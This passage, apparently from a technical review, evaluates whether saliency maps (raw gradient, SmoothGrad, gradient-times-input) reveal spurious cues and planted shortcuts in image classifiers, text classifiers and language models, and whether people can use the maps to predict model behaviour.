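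They then compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The table gives the results for images with the hospital tag.

| Images | Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Raw gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knees | Raw gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
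| Dogs | Raw gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The numbers in the second column are nearly as high as those in the first. For the dogs, the raw gradient map of the normal network matched the tag slightly better than the map of the network that relied on the tag. A bright tag in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. Part of the similarity may arise simply because the ideal map is mostly dark, so any other mostly dark map will resemble it. SmoothGrad had no consistent advantage over the raw gradient.

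The blurred background was harder to detect. Similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.30 for both methods, even though the images contained the cue. This result is less certain because another table in the appendix lists 0.70 for the raw gradient and 0.84 for SmoothGrad on the hand X-rays, apparently for the same comparison. The paper does not explain the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a network relies on a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class it is supposed to indicate. But a user who can add the cue to an image can also measure how often the network's answer changes, which is how the researchers established which networks relied on it. This measurement needs no map and avoids the false alarms in the table.

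### Discovering an unsuspected cue

A user who does not suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains it. If 1% of the images have a tag, a random sample of 50 will include none about 60% of the time. In that case, the maps can reveal the problem only if maps of untagged images show some sign of it.

For images without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the network that relied on the tag with those of the normal network. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the raw gradient and SmoothGrad. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem, but by their own scale these figures indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The difference is of little use to the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison. The experiments with separate halves of a training set showed that even two sound networks can have quite different maps. *Explainer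 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare methods of different types.

Leakage, where a map highlights a feature's usual position even when the feature is absent, can occasionally help reveal that a model uses that feature. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images with a planted marker. The brightest point of the saliency map fell on the marker in 96% of marked images, and on the marker's usual position in 56% of clean images. Someone who noticed the same empty spot highlighted in many images would have good reason to investigate. This depends on the marker having a fixed position, and a viewer of a single map could easily dismiss the spot as visual noise.

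Sometimes a network makes a mistake because a cue it relies on is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images, and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap of one such mistake could not show the patch, because the photograph did not contain it. A search for the training images that most influenced the answer did find sheep with the patch.

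### Planted words

Text classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can invent words that occur nowhere else. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of shortcut in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments:

- **Single token:** one invented word determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the invented word determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
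- **Ordered pair:** two invented words are present, and their order determines the label.

The researchers added examples with a shortcut, enlarging each dataset by 20%. They tested an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer that classifies text. Both models classified nearly 100% of new shortcut examples correctly when trained on the enlarged data, but only 50%, the level of guessing, when trained on the original data. The planted words must therefore have determined the answers of the models trained on the enlarged data.

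A gradient for text contains one derivative for every number in a token's embedding, so the user has to reduce these derivatives to one score per token. Suppose one token has the gradient (3, −3, 1, −1) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Their means are 0 and 0.5, so the second token ranks higher. Their L2 norms (the square root of the sum of squares) are about 4.5 and 1, so the first token ranks higher. Positive and negative terms can also cancel in gradient-times-input.

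The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top in short film reviews. The top means first place for the single-token shortcut and either of the first two places for the other two shortcuts.

| Model | Score per token | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Raw gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
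| BERT | Gradient-times-input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | Raw gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Raw gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| LSTM | Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

For BERT, the same derivatives gave almost perfect results with either the L2 norm or the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, and poor results with the mean. Using the gradient of the probability instead of the class score made little difference. Bastings and colleagues think the mean explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in film reviews only 12–13% of the time.

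The L2 norm, the best method for BERT, was not the best for the LSTM, where it usually found one word of a pair and missed the other. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go 26 places down the ranking, on average, to find both words of the context shortcut. Gradient-times-input did better on the short reviews but scored only 0.35 for the context shortcut in long ones. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. All their results come from one training run per model.

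Success with one planted word therefore does not guarantee success with two, even for the same model and reviews. The invented words also made the task easier than it would be in practice, where a developer who does not know the shortcut will see ordinary words at the top of the ranking and have to decide which of them should not be there.

### Large language models and vision transformers

Newer tests have not settled whether the good result for BERT holds for large language models. Unlike BERT, which gives one answer for a whole text, a generative model produces its answer one token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that noise in the attributions can accumulate over these steps.

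*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted a link between actors' names and the labels of film reviews, then traced how a large language model used it. Some of the model's later attention heads responded to the names and changed the prediction, in some cases before the model had processed the whole review. A method based on these heads separated the planted names from other words better than existing attribution methods did. The result fits the older finding that a standard method can miss a simple shortcut, but it does not show how the raw gradient or gradient-times-input performs individually.

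*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted cues in classifiers that combine images and text. It scored each method by the overlap between the region it marked and the true cue, as a share of the total area the two covered. The paper's own method scored 0.97 on images of digits and 0.84 on medical images. The best existing method scored 0.56 and 0.15, so even a small, deliberately planted mark can be hard to locate in a medical image. Both papers test a new method of their own on cues they planted themselves, so the size of the advantage calls for some caution.

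For vision transformers, most of the evidence on the three methods comes from tests without a planted cue. Besides the removal test described earlier, *DAVE* measures how much of a SmoothGrad or gradient-times-input map falls inside a box around the object, which shows only whether the map highlights the object. Neither test can replace one with a planted cue, so the older results for convolutional networks can't be assumed to hold for transformers.

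### Can people use the maps?

A map can contain the right information without helping the person who looks at it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues.

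Without the warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the defective one a 3. Participants who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps may therefore have raised some doubt, but a 3 is not a rejection, and the warning did not lower the rating. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was ineffective with or without the warning. Only participants who had the warning and a different method, which tests for a concept the user chooses, gave the defective classifier a 2.

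Ratings like these, or those from the 65 students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues, do not show whether people understand the model. A stricter test is whether they can predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for such a test and analysed results from the 723 who passed screening. Each person studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and did this twice more with other images, studying five and predicting seven each time. One control group saw heatmaps that did not depend on the model.

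The first of three tasks used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a classifier that distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to a layperson. The third used an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives accuracy over the three rounds combined, relative to that of people who saw no heatmaps. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

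| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Independent of the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit in the first two tasks, and the raw gradient did so in the leaves task. Gradient-times-input gave no statistically significant benefit in any task. In the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had studied SmoothGrad maps predicted 78.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 73.3% for the raw gradient, 67.9% for gradient-times-input and 62.9% without maps.

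This result is more favourable to SmoothGrad than the dog-breed study, and it suggests that maps can help people discover a cue. But two conditions made the cue easier to find. The classifier got half of the husky and wolf images wrong, which made it obvious that something other than the animal mattered, and the background was visible in every image. Neither condition would hold for an engineer checking an accurate classifier that relies on a rare hospital tag.

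None of the maps helped viewers with the foxes. Colin and colleagues measured the maps' faithfulness with a test that removes pixels, and found that the less useful maps were, if anything, slightly more faithful. They favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which region matters but not which property of that region the classifier uses. If the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, the viewer still does not know whether the classifier responds to the ears' shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the study had only three tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of that similarity from whatever else made the foxes difficult.
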